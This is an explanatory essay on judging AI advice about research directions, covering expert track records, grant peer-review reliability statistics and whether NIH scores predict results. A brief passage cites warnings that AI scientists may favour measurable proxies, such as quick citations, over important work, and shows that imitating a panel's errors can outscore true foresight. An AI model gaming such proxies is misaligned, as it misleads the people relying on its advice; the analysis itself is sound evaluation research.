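# Evaluating AI advice on research direction when peer review is noisy and vindication takes decades

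## What a research-direction adviser does and what makes a record checkable

A research direction is a line of work that a laboratory, a funder or a whole field could pursue for years, such as the search for high-temperature superconductors or the attempt to treat cancer with a patient's own immune cells. Heads of laboratories and grant panels have usually chosen among directions. They have to choose before the results are in, because money and people that go to one direction cannot go to another. AI systems now do much of the daily technical work at some AI companies, which raises the question of whether they could also advise on this choice, and how anyone could tell whether the advice was good.

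Suppose a laboratory working on antibiotic resistance can pay for one new group for six years. The group could work on bacteriophages, the viruses that infect and kill bacteria, or on compounds that restore the power of drugs that have stopped working. The director gives an AI system both plans, the relevant literature and the budget, and asks which to fund. The system recommends bacteriophages, estimates a 70 percent chance that this is the better choice, and gives its reasons. An administrator files all of this with the date.

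A recommendation recorded this way is a call, and an adviser's track record is their calls set beside what later happened. Ideally, the track record would show whether each call was vindicated, meaning that the field came to accept the direction as worth pursuing. The date stops anyone from adjusting the advice afterwards. The reasons help to separate foresight from luck. If the bacteriophage work succeeds only as a diagnostic tool, and the system had predicted a treatment, the call looks much less impressive. The ability being evaluated is research taste, which means telling in advance which research is worth doing.

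Researchers already give AI models smaller versions of this task. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, reasoning that some proposals matter far more than others and that a bad start can set a team back badly.

### Choosing, designing and carrying out

Choosing a research direction differs from designing or running an experiment. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrates the difference with the careers of the company's staff. Beginners do tasks like fixing a broken export button, more experienced people work out for themselves how to investigate a network that slows down under heavy load, and the most senior staff decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment,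 but that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) classifies the work of the company's own agents using a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI. The scheme's "Decide" category covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources, and is separate from designing, building and running. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output in August 2026. That figure is weak evidence about who decides, because a decision takes far fewer words than a codebase. OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities is more informative, though it is a company's description of itself.

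The distinction matters for a track record because work near the execution end often has a built-in measure of success. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing correctness checks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speedup of about 52 times, where a skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach four times. Experimental design can be scored in a similar way. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) count picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but they measure only the experimental part. They fix the problem, have a separate coding agent do the implementation, and compare how much computation a model and a human expert need to reach the same score. No equivalent test exists for advice on direction, such as "bacteriophages, not compounds".

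It is tempting to let a good record in execution vouch for advice on direction. Research on human experts suggests caution.

### When a record can reveal skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to expertise from opposite sides. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often settle on a workable plan without comparing options at all. Kahneman had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army, felt sure that he knew how each would turn out, and then saw statistics from the training school that put the validity of the assessments at almost nothing. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), nonetheless agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

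- The environment must have high validity, which means stable relationships between cues that one could identify and what happens next.
- The expert must have had an adequate chance to learn those relationships, through long practice and feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

A field can have high validity even when chance affects its outcomes. Poker does, because good bets improve a player's prospects even though they don't win every hand. Long-term political forecasting, in their view, does not have high validity. They cite Philip Tetlock's study, in which highly educated experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers. Some forecasters in such a field will still be right by luck, and they may well mistake their luck for skill.

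People can also be expert at one task and not at a closely related one. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Weather forecasters do better with temperature and rain than with hail. Financial analysts may judge a firm's commercial prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. A review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein discuss, lists physicists and mathematicians among the professions with real expertise and stockbrokers and personnel selectors among those without it. A physicist who solves hard problems might still lack expertise in predicting which problem will reward ten years of work. Nobody has shown that AI skill divides along the same lines as human skill, but Anthropic's account of Claude describes a division of this kind.

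Kahneman and Klein asked when a person can acquire skill, but the reader of a track record wants to know when an onlooker can detect it. An AI system might have learned to recognize promising work from the scientific papers in its training data, even if its user has no past recommendations with known outcomes to check. Kahneman and Klein's requirements for replacing human judgment with an algorithm are more relevant to detecting skill. They include a reliable and measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, and some assurance that changing conditions will not make the algorithm obsolete. These requirements are all hard to meet when choosing a research direction, including the last, because a successful direction changes the field in which the next choice arises.

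The psychologist Robin Hogarth, in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (2002), calls a learning environment kind if people receive accurate and timely feedback, and wicked if feedback is lacking or misleading, which can make people confident in wrong answers. His best-known example is a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who had a reputation for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands in between. The patients he picked out did fall ill, so his record looked superb, but he had infected them.

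An influential research adviser could build the same sort of record without acting in bad faith. If a recommendation brings a direction money and good students, the direction will produce results partly for that reason. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) describe a similar case in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*. A personnel manager hires the applicants with high test scores and gives them excellent mentors, which raises their performance. The manager never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. They note that a larger sample might not help when the mismatch is systematic, as it is here.

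A good choice can also fail if it is carried out badly. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, notes that the result of a single attempt also depends on the quality of the later work and on the environment. It therefore compares attempts that were identical up to the moment of choice.

Five properties drawn from these accounts let an onlooker tell skill from luck. People agree on the outcome, they learn it soon, there are many comparable cases, the outcome depends mainly on the choice, and the onlooker can also see what happened to the rejected option.

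| Property | Chess | Weather forecasting | Research direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed outcome | The rules define win, draw and loss | Instruments measure rain and temperature | Experts dispute what counts as success, and may change their minds |
| Quick feedback | Usually within hours | Usually within days | Years, sometimes decades |
| Many comparable cases | Thousands of games under the same rules | Daily forecasts for many places | Few large choices, each unlike the last |
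| Outcome depends mainly on the choice | Largely; ratings allow for the opponent's strength | Forecasts do not affect the weather, so accuracy depends on the forecaster and on chance | Only partly; funding, staff and luck also count |
| Outcome seen for the rejected option | Players can go back to the position and try the other move | The same afternoon tests every rival forecast | Often unseen, because nobody pursued it |

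Weather forecasting has its great advantage in the last row. If one forecaster predicts rain and another predicts sun, a single afternoon shows which was right. In research, a rival laboratory sometimes takes up the direction that the first one turned down, but this gives only a partial view because the rival has different people and a different budget.

### Scoring a player who is stronger than the judges

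Chess programs have been stronger than every human for years, but people can still score them easily, because an arbiter has to know the rules and recognise checkmate, not find the moves. Kahneman and Klein single out chess ratings as a rare standardised measure of expertise, since they are based on wins and losses against other rated players. In the widely used Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to take about 91 percent of the points between them. The calculation is the same for two beginners as for two programs, and the person doing it doesn't need to be good at chess.

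Kahneman and Klein note that chess players who could not have found a move by Fischer or Kasparov could still recognise that it was right when somebody led them through it.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, attribute AI's recent scientific successes to its output being checkable. Experiments constrain protein structures, formal systems verify proofs, and tests execute code. No such check exists for deciding which untested idea deserves attention. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, make a similar point about open-ended research, where a team must pick its direction before it has a verifiable objective.

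The judges have to decide for themselves what counts as a win, and their scores become misleading when the adviser is better than they are. Suppose that one of two directions is better, and that a panel picks it 70 percent of the time. A perfect adviser will agree with the panel whenever the panel is right, which is 70 percent of the time. An adviser that is right as often as the panel, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the panel's, will agree with it in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of cases. An adviser that copies the panel, mistakes included, will agree every time, so if advisers are scored only on agreement, it will score 30 points higher than the perfect adviser.

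Baig and colleagues score models by agreement with experienced researchers, because they see no alternative for the tasks that are hardest to verify. That seems reasonable while models still make mistakes that experts would catch. But agreement could rise because a model's judgment has improved or because it imitates the experts more closely, so agreement alone cannot show that a model has surpassed them.

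The adviser could try to lead the panel through its reasoning, as a grandmaster might. But a chess demonstration ends in a position that anyone can play out, while the case for a research direction ends in a forecast. Kahneman and Klein warn that people's confidence often follows the internal consistency of their information rather than its quality, so a coherent argument for bacteriophages may persuade the panel whether or not bacteriophages work.

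### Reliability, validity and proxy outcomes

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when repeated. If two panels score the same plans very differently, the scores are unreliable, and reviewers of research agree rather little. Validity is how well a measurement tracks what it is supposed to track. Kahneman and Klein apply the word to environments, but here it applies to scores. If a panel agreed perfectly about which plan is more fashionable, its scores would be highly reliable but might be useless for predicting which plan will be vindicated.

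Poor reliability also lowers validity. Kahneman and Klein describe a study of 861 patients in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality-test profiles. Goldberg then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments and tested both the clinician and the model on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, even though they had no extra information about the patients. The models applied the same weights every time, while the clinicians' inconsistency made them less accurate.

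A proxy outcome is an early, measurable result that people use in place of the one they care about, such as citations after three years in place of vindication. Gong and colleagues use the journal's prestige tier instead of citations, because citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. They describe the tier as a proxy for a field's evaluation of the work, not for its true quality. Journal tiers are quick to look up and exist for thousands of papers, but they still depend on the judgment of the editors and reviewers who decide what each journal publishes.

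Using proxies to choose research directions brings a further danger. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of systems that improve themselves, relays a warning that AI scientists are prone to the McNamara fallacy when selecting problems, putting what can be measured ahead of what is important. An adviser whose reputation depends on three-year citation counts has an incentive to recommend work that will be cited quickly.

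The director in the bacteriophage case could write down in advance what would count as success, pay for a small trial of the rejected compounds, or accept an early proxy and hope that it matches the later verdict. Each option would involve extra work or risk, but would supply a property that the chess arbiter already has. Which of the missing properties can people supply in this way?

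## How far experts agree when they judge research proposals

An agreed outcome seems the easiest of the five properties to supply, because the director could ask several experts which plan is better. When the director receives the advice, expert opinion is the only standard for judging it, since neither the bacteriophages nor the compounds have produced any results. But an adviser's agreement with experts is hard to interpret without knowing how well the experts agree with each other.

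Most of the evidence comes from grant review, in which several scientists independently score the same proposal. A proposal is narrower than a research direction, and its score also depends on the methods it proposes. Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, asked 605 experienced reviewers to score short statements about invented proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In every version, the reviewers' overall score was more closely related to their score for "approach", meaning the methods, than to their score for the work's significance.

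### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Scores vary between proposals, because reviewers in general like some better than others, and they vary within a proposal, because its reviewers disagree. The ICC is the share of the total variation that lies between proposals:

ICC = variance between proposals / (variance between proposals + variance within proposals)

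An ICC of 0 means that knowing one reviewer's score for a proposal doesn't help you guess another's. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) explains that an ICC of 0.30 means two reviews of the same proposal correlate at 0.30 on average.

Funders usually rely on the average of several reviews, which is more reliable than any single one because the reviewers' individual reactions partly cancel out. If R is the ICC for one reviewer, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviewers:

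R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With R = 0.30 and three reviewers, this comes to 0.90 / 1.60, or about 0.56. Each extra reviewer helps less than the one before. A second reviewer raises reliability from 0.30 to 0.46, while a tenth raises it only from 0.79 to 0.81. Researchers commonly call a reliability of 0.75 "good", and seven reviewers would just reach it. The formula assumes that the extra reviewers are as reliable as the existing ones and that their errors are independent.

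### What funders' records show

In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) started with 134,991 reviews gathered by four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. They removed incomplete records and applications with only one review of a given type, which left 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications. All the reviewers used a scale from 1 to 7. The team fixed its questions and methods before running the analysis.

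| Funder | Reviews analysed | Average distance from the application's mean score | ICC, one reviewer | ICC, average of the funder's usual number | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 4,909 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 1,332 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council of Norway | 75,184 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 7,859 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 |

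The funders used between three and five reviewers per application on average, far fewer than they would need for good reliability.

A funder could correct for some reviewers being harsher than others, but Hesselberg and colleagues found that rescaling each reviewer's scores to remove all harshness and leniency would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5 percent. They also modelled the variance in disagreement, meaning the variation in how far reviews lie from their application's average. Stable reviewer tendencies explained only 3.1 percent of it, though this figure doesn't directly measure the effect of harshness on scores. About 24 percent lay between applications, some of which divided reviewers much more than others. Another 55 percent remained after the model had accounted for applications, reviewers, programmes and funders. This remainder includes individual reviewers' reactions to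 particular applications, as well as chance.

Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed more than general panel members, by about 15 percent of the average level of disagreement. They had expected the specialists to agree more. Specialists may notice more of the questions on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the hardest applications; the data cannot separate these explanations. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* (2016) also found that scores differed slightly more between pairs of more expert reviewers. In the Norwegian data, in-depth reviews showed about 6 percent less disagreement. A laboratory that recruits better specialists to judge an AI system's advice might get better judgments, but it shouldn't expect more agreement.

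The results from Austria are similar. Mutz and colleagues analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. They found an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.26 for a single reviewer and 0.50 for the average rating from a proposal's reviewers, of whom there were typically 2.8. The ICC for a single reviewer ranged from 0.18 in the biosciences to 0.32 in the humanities.

The humanities result is compatible with the Norwegian data, in which the humanities had the most disagreement of any field, because the two studies measured different things. Hesselberg and colleagues measured disagreement in points on the scale, while an ICC also depends on how much the proposals differ. In one of the Austrian models, humanities reviewers disagreed more in points than natural science reviewers (the variance within proposals was about 157 versus 134), but their proposals also varied more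 (the variance between proposals was 80.6 versus 35.5), which gave the humanities the higher ICC.

Reviewers do not seem to agree much more when they judge finished work. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean ICC of 0.34. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce, averaged 0.17. Even these figures may be too high, because larger studies found less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues suspect that journals publish small studies mainly when they show high agreement. They found no difference in agreement between disciplines, and cite the view of Cole, a sociologist of science, that every discipline lacks consensus at its research frontier. If Cole is right, experts are likely to disagree about which research direction to choose, because that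 choice is about the frontier.

Selections based on scores with a reliability of 0.50 can include many mistakes. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, derive a selection's error rate from its reliability and the share of candidates selected. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and a funder picks the top fifth of proposals using average scores with a reliability of 0.50. About 43 percent of the winners would fall outside the top fifth as ranked by an unlimited number of similar reviewers. With a single reviewer whose ICC was 0.25, the figure would be about 56 percent. The real error rates would be at least this high, since even an unlimited number of reviewers might favour the wrong proposals.

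### Why agreement falls on a shortlist

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

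The choice of applications may explain part of this. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had funded all of them, some immediately and others after revision. The reviewers had only good and excellent proposals to rank.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) argue in *When zero may not be zero* that this effect, called range restriction, can by itself produce an ICC near zero. To illustrate, suppose that five proposals would receive average scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 across very many reviewers. The variance between these scores is 200. If each actual reviewer's score is 20 points too high or too low at random, the variance within each proposal is 400. The ICC for one reviewer is then 200 / (200 + 400), or 0.33.

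Suppose the same reviewers see only the two best proposals, at 70 and 80. The variance between proposals drops to 25 while the reviewers' errors stay the same, so the ICC falls to 25 / (25 + 400), or about 0.06. Averaging four reviewers' scores gives a reliability of 0.67 for the full set but only 0.20 for the top pair. Reliability falls because the differences between proposals are smaller, not because the reviewers are worse. An experiment with a few dozen proposals could easily estimate an ICC this low as zero.

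Erosheva and colleagues tested the argument on complete sets of submissions to the NIH and to the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Schmaling and Gallo report ICCs of 0.61 and 0.64 for the full range of applications, against 0.00 to 0.50 in seven earlier studies, several of which had used only the stronger applications. These figures appear to describe averages of several reviewers, which would put them close to the 0.50 to 0.65 found in Norway. The results make it doubtful that reviewers agree on nothing, but they don't show that reviewers are highly reliable.

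The Norwegian data show the same effect at Foundation Dam. Its reviewers' scores differed by the fewest points, but it had the lowest ICC because its scores covered the narrowest range.

Range restriction matters for an AI adviser because a director rarely needs help rejecting a hopeless plan. The difficult choices are among shortlisted proposals, where experts agree least. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81 to 82 percent of cases for poorer applications, but in only 33 to 35 percent for the best ones. This gap is partly due to the cut-off, since the unfundable scores covered much more of the scale. Still, a laboratory that tested an adviser on both strong and weak proposals would learn little about how well it chooses among strong ones.

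An ICC is low when proposals are alike, but also when they differ in ways that reviewers cannot see. A low ICC within a shortlist therefore does not establish that the options are about equally good, or that the choice between them hardly matters. Two plans with nearly identical scores might lead to very different results ten years later.

### High agreement in the Marie Curie Actions

The strongest contrary evidence comes from the Marie Curie Actions, a large European Union programme that funds researchers' training and mobility. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, studied 24,897 proposals from 2007 to 2013. Three raters scored each proposal remotely and then met to agree on a final score. For half the proposals, the raters' scores differed from their mean by an average of 5.4 points or less on a 100-point scale. The intraclass correlation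 (ICC) was 0.67.

The 5.4 points are less impressive than they sound, because most proposals scored well and the standard deviation of the final scores was only 11 points. Pina and colleagues do not specify whether the ICC of 0.67 describes one rater or the average of three, but their other results point to the average. Different raters' scores on the same criterion, such as scientific quality or impact, correlated at only about 0.29 to 0.37. If the criteria carry equal weight and vary equally, the published correlations imply that two raters' overall scores correlate at about 0.39. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives a reliability of 0.66 for the average of three raters, very close to the reported 0.67.

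So a single Marie Curie rater probably has a reliability of about 0.4. That is clearly higher than the Norwegian and Austrian figures, which shows that agreement can vary with the programme and its procedures. But it is still far too low for one expert's rating to substitute for another's.

Pina and colleagues also found that each rater's scores on different criteria were much more closely related than different raters' scores on the same criterion. They infer that raters form a general impression and then score each criterion to match it. This makes it harder to isolate experts' opinion of a research direction, because a separate score for "choice of direction" might just repeat the general impression.

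### Whether disagreement is error or useful diversity

Some researchers think funders should want disagreement among reviewers. Bailar, whom Bornmann and colleagues quote, regards very high agreement as a sign that the reviewers are too alike and some of them redundant. Langfeldt, whom they also cite, argues that a panel with low agreement may be highly competent because it represents many views of what makes research valuable. In the bacteriophage case, a microbiologist and a hospital doctor might reach different verdicts because one knows how quickly bacteria develop resistance to the viruses and the other knows how hard a clinical trial would be to run.

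For the same reason, Hill objects in *peer review agreement* to turning opinions into numbers early and averaging them. If the doctor gives a plan 2 out of 7 and the microbiologist gives it 6, the average of 4 matches neither opinion and leaves out the reasons for both.

But differences in expertise can't explain all the disagreement, because reviewers also disagree with themselves. Schmaling and Gallo asked 83 of their reviewers to score the same statements again two weeks later. Everyone in a group had read the same text, so the ICC between the two occasions indicates how much of the disagreement between reviewers lasted. For a statement that described an outstanding proposal, the ICC averaged 0.52 across the six scores, so roughly half of the differences between reviewers persisted. For proposals with described weaknesses, it averaged between 0.31 and 0.47. These figures are rough, because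 the groups for these versions had only 26 to 30 people each and the second questionnaire used adjectives instead of numbers. Even so, a good part of the disagreement seems to have come from temporary variation in each reviewer's scores.

Lasting differences between reviewers may still have little to do with scientific judgment. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes a researcher on the study by Pier and colleagues, who said that each reviewer was internally consistent but that reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score. Two reviewers might therefore agree on a proposal's weaknesses and still give it very different scores.

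The evidence on whether training reduces this sort of disagreement is mixed. In *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015), a short video increased agreement among 75 public health professors, but they were matching short descriptions to points on a scale, not judging whole proposals. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with reviewers at Foundation Dam. Half received a detailed comparison of their own scoring with the committee's, and half received only general information. The detailed feedback did not bring the reviewers' scores closer together.

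These findings suggest that reviewers disagree partly because some make errors and partly because their views really differ, but nobody has measured the proportions well. The proportions matter less when a panel is deciding what to fund than when it is grading an adviser. Hesselberg and colleagues argue in their 2026 study that if a different set of qualified reviewers would probably have reversed a funding decision, the process is unreliable whatever the cause of the disagreement. But when the panel is grading an adviser, an adviser that sides with the doctor will lose marks even if the doctor is right and the other three reviewers are wrong.

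### What disagreement does to an adviser's score

Suppose that an AI system scores a set of proposals and that a laboratory calculates the correlation between its scores and a panel's. Unreliable scores on either side will weaken this correlation. The standard formula for the effect, known as attenuation, is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the adviser × reliability of the panel)

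The true correlation here is between the adviser's stable judgment and the panel reviewers' shared judgment, which is the average that a very large number of such reviewers would converge on. The adviser's reliability is how consistent its scores are when it is asked the same question again, and it equals 1 if they never change.

Suppose the single-reviewer ICC is 0.25, close to the Norwegian and Austrian values, and an adviser is perfectly consistent and tracks the reviewers' shared judgment exactly. Its correlation with one reviewer will be √0.25, or 0.50. The average of four reviewers has a reliability of 1.00 / 1.75, or 0.57, so the adviser's correlation with that average will be about 0.76. If scores follow a bell curve, these correlations also determine how often the adviser would agree with the reviewers about which of two randomly chosen proposals is better.

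| Yardstick | Reliability | Highest expected correlation | Highest expected agreement on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.25 | 0.50 | 67% |
| Average of 4 reviewers | 0.57 | 0.76 | 77% |
| Average of 12 reviewers | 0.80 | 0.89 | 85% |

The limits are lower on a shortlist. The ICC for the top pair in the earlier example was 0.06, so the best possible adviser's scores would correlate at only 0.24 with one reviewer's scores and 0.45 with the average of four reviewers' scores.

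*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) notes that low agreement between reviewers limits how well any outside system can match them. It gives a typical range of 0.2 to 0.4 for the correlation between two reviewers. The limit for a perfectly consistent adviser is the square root of that correlation, or roughly 0.45 to 0.63. This is higher than the correlation between two reviewers because the adviser's scores need not contain a reviewer's noise.

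An adviser's correlation with a panel should therefore be compared with a human reviewer's. With an ICC of 0.25, another reviewer of the same kind would correlate at about 0.38 with the average of the other four. An AI system that reached 0.45 would agree with the panel's average more closely than a typical reviewer does, even though 0.45 is well below a perfect score of 1. The same reasoning applies to the raters whose preferences Baig and colleagues used in *TASTE*.

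A laboratory can also reverse the formula, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities to estimate the true correlation. The result is sensitive to the estimate of the panel's reliability. If a perfectly consistent adviser correlates at 0.30 with single reviewers, the corrected correlation is 0.60 when the reviewers' ICC is 0.25, but 0.95 when it is 0.10. Those two ICCs are hard to distinguish in a small study, so the same adviser could appear mediocre or nearly perfect.

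More reviewers per proposal would give a more reliable standard, although a dozen specialists for every pair of plans would be expensive. Discussion is a cheaper way to increase agreement, but it can make judgments look more reliable than they are. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement on a scale called Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so a different panel would probably have reached a different consensus. Discussion changed scores much less in the Marie Curie meetings, where the final scores correlated at 0.96 with the averages from before the discussion.

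According to Hesselberg and colleagues, the most direct way to test a panel's reliability is to have independent panels judge the same applications, but this is usually too expensive. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS ran this kind of test on submitted papers in 2014.

### A reliable panel can still be wrong

Reliable scores are not necessarily valid. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee point out that researchers measure agreement partly because grant review has no gold standard for a good outcome. Averaging cancels errors only to the extent that they are independent. If all twelve reviewers learned from the same textbooks that bacteriophages are a dead end, their average score will fully reflect that belief, and the ICC cannot show whether the belief is true.

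As in the earlier example of a panel that was right 70 percent of the time, an adviser can outscore a perfect one by copying the panel's mistakes, and so can an ordinary reviewer who shares them. Suppose that reviewers' shared judgment correlates at 0.4 with eventual vindication, a number invented for this example. An adviser that foresaw vindication perfectly would then correlate at 0.4 with the shared judgment, and at 0.4 × 0.76, or about 0.30, with the average of four reviewers. An adviser that reproduced the shared judgment would correlate at 0.76 with that average, and an ordinary human reviewer at about 0.38.

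## Whether expert scores predict results, and what is missing when proposals are rejected

The correlation of 0.4 between reviewers' judgment and vindication was invented. The real correlation matters for an AI adviser because a system that learns only to agree with review panels will predict results about as well as the panels do. Much of the evidence on predictive validity, which is how well a score predicts a later outcome, comes from NIH grants.

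NIH panels rank applications on a percentile scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better. A score of 10 means roughly a tenth of the panel's applications did at least as well. The NIH's institutes then fund applications roughly in order of score until the money runs out. The cut-off is called the payline.

### What NIH scores predict

An analysis covered 137,215 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. It counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that drew on the work. A review score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer papers and 14 percent fewer patents.

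The figures above compare grants from the same panel and year, and adjust for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. This allows for the possibility that panels favour famous applicants, who would be cited a lot anyway. The gap in citations was 19 percent without any adjustment, and most of it remained after adjustment. The panels seem to have learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' records.

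Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analyzed only the 102,740 grants from the same data with scores of 20 or better. They chose this range because paylines now seldom go above 20 and have been near 10 at some institutes. Within it, the score accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in results. The more cited half of the grants had an average score of 9.2, and the less cited half had 9.9. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 percent produced no citations.

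According to Fang and colleagues, a grant drawn at random from the more cited half would have a better score than one drawn at random from the less cited half about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. An AI system that reproduced the panels' scores exactly would have the same 54 percent accuracy.

The two analyses are compatible because they answer different questions. In the range that Fang and colleagues studied, each percentile point corresponded to an average difference of 9.6 citations. Two grants ten points apart would therefore differ by an expected 96 citations, which is a lot when the median grant in the full dataset had 116. But the standard deviation was 574, because a few grants led to papers that thousands of others cited. With that much variation, a difference of 96 is too small to detect by comparing two grants, though it is clear across thousands. The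 scores are therefore useful to an agency with a huge portfolio but of very little use to a director choosing between two good plans.

Fang and colleagues also suspect that some of the correlation is spurious. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while paylines became stricter, so recent grants would have both better scores and more citations even if the panels could not predict results. This is a fair concern about their own figures, which they could not adjust for award year. It is a weaker objection to the larger analysis, where the association with citations remained intact among grants from the same year and panel.

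They mention two smaller studies that found no correlation, one of just over 400 grants and one of 1,492. The smaller study is not strong evidence that there is no correlation. If the true correlation is 0.09, which would explain about 1 percent of the variation, an estimate from 400 grants has a standard error of 0.05, so the study could easily miss it.

### Why funded grants cannot settle the question

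Both analyses look only at grants that the NIH funded. Lindner and Nakamura (2015) argue in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* that such data cannot provide a valid test, whatever the results. Their reasons are good, although the conclusion was convenient for their employer, the NIH's Center for Scientific Review, which manages most of the review panels.

Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 new applications from 2007 and 2008, of which the NIH funded 17.4 percent. Almost all of the funded applications, 97 percent, had scores of 30 or better. Such a narrow range of scores can hide a strong relationship between scores and results, a problem known as range restriction. Lindner and Nakamura cite a test that the psychologist Robert Thorndike developed for trainee pilots. Its scores correlated at 0.64 with success in training across all the candidates, but at only 0.18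 among the 13 percent with the best scores.

Statisticians have a formula to correct for this effect. If percentile scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, it turns Fang and colleagues' correlation of 0.09 into about 0.41 for the full range of applications. But the formula assumes that citations keep falling at the same rate outside the observed range. At 9.6 citations per percentile point, the average grant would reach zero citations at about the 45th percentile, so the rate has to change somewhere. Finding out where would require funding some of the weaker proposals and counting their citations.

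The NIH funds a few applications with poor scores, but not at random. About 15 percent of the awards in Lindner and Nakamura's data went to applications that would not have been funded on scores alone. Institute staff read the critiques and picked the applications they thought stood out. Among applications with scores between 35 and 40, they funded fewer than one in 32. These exceptions are likely to be better than their scores indicate, which weakens the measured link between scores and results. In the larger analysis, among the 1 percent of funded grants with scores above 50, worse scores were even associated with more citations.

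The funded project can also differ from the proposal the panel scored. Institutes negotiate with applicants, who may correct a weak design or drop an unnecessary experiment. Lindner and Nakamura found that the worse a proposal's score was, the more the NIH cut its budget and length, and the longer it took to make the award. They read this as a sign of heavier revision. If so, a panel that correctly identified a serious flaw could still appear wrong because the applicant fixed it before the work began.

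Their last objection is to citations themselves. Scientists often cite papers because they support an argument, and striking results attract citations even when they are exaggerated or wrong. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) did not study review scores, but their paper *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. They compared 1,594 grants for work in the NIH's own laboratories with 97,054 grants to outside institutions. The outside grants yielded more papers and citations per dollar, while the internal ones yielded more research that influenced later clinical work. An adviser that favoured one type of grant would therefore have a good or bad record depending on which outcome the evaluator picked.

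Lindner and Nakamura would want a proper test to have the funder choose projects at random from the whole range of scores, the scientists carry them out as proposed, and the evaluators use a measure that rewards valid findings as well as influential ones. Without such a test, the larger analysis supports the claim that panels know something about the grants they approve, and Fang and colleagues' reanalysis supports the claim that this knowledge helps little in ranking two strong applications. Neither provides much evidence about the applications that the NIH turned down.

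### Two committees at NeurIPS

Conference papers avoid part of this problem because a rejected paper already exists, so its authors can publish it elsewhere and other people can cite it. NeurIPS has data on both accepted and rejected papers, and on what happens when a second committee judges the same work.

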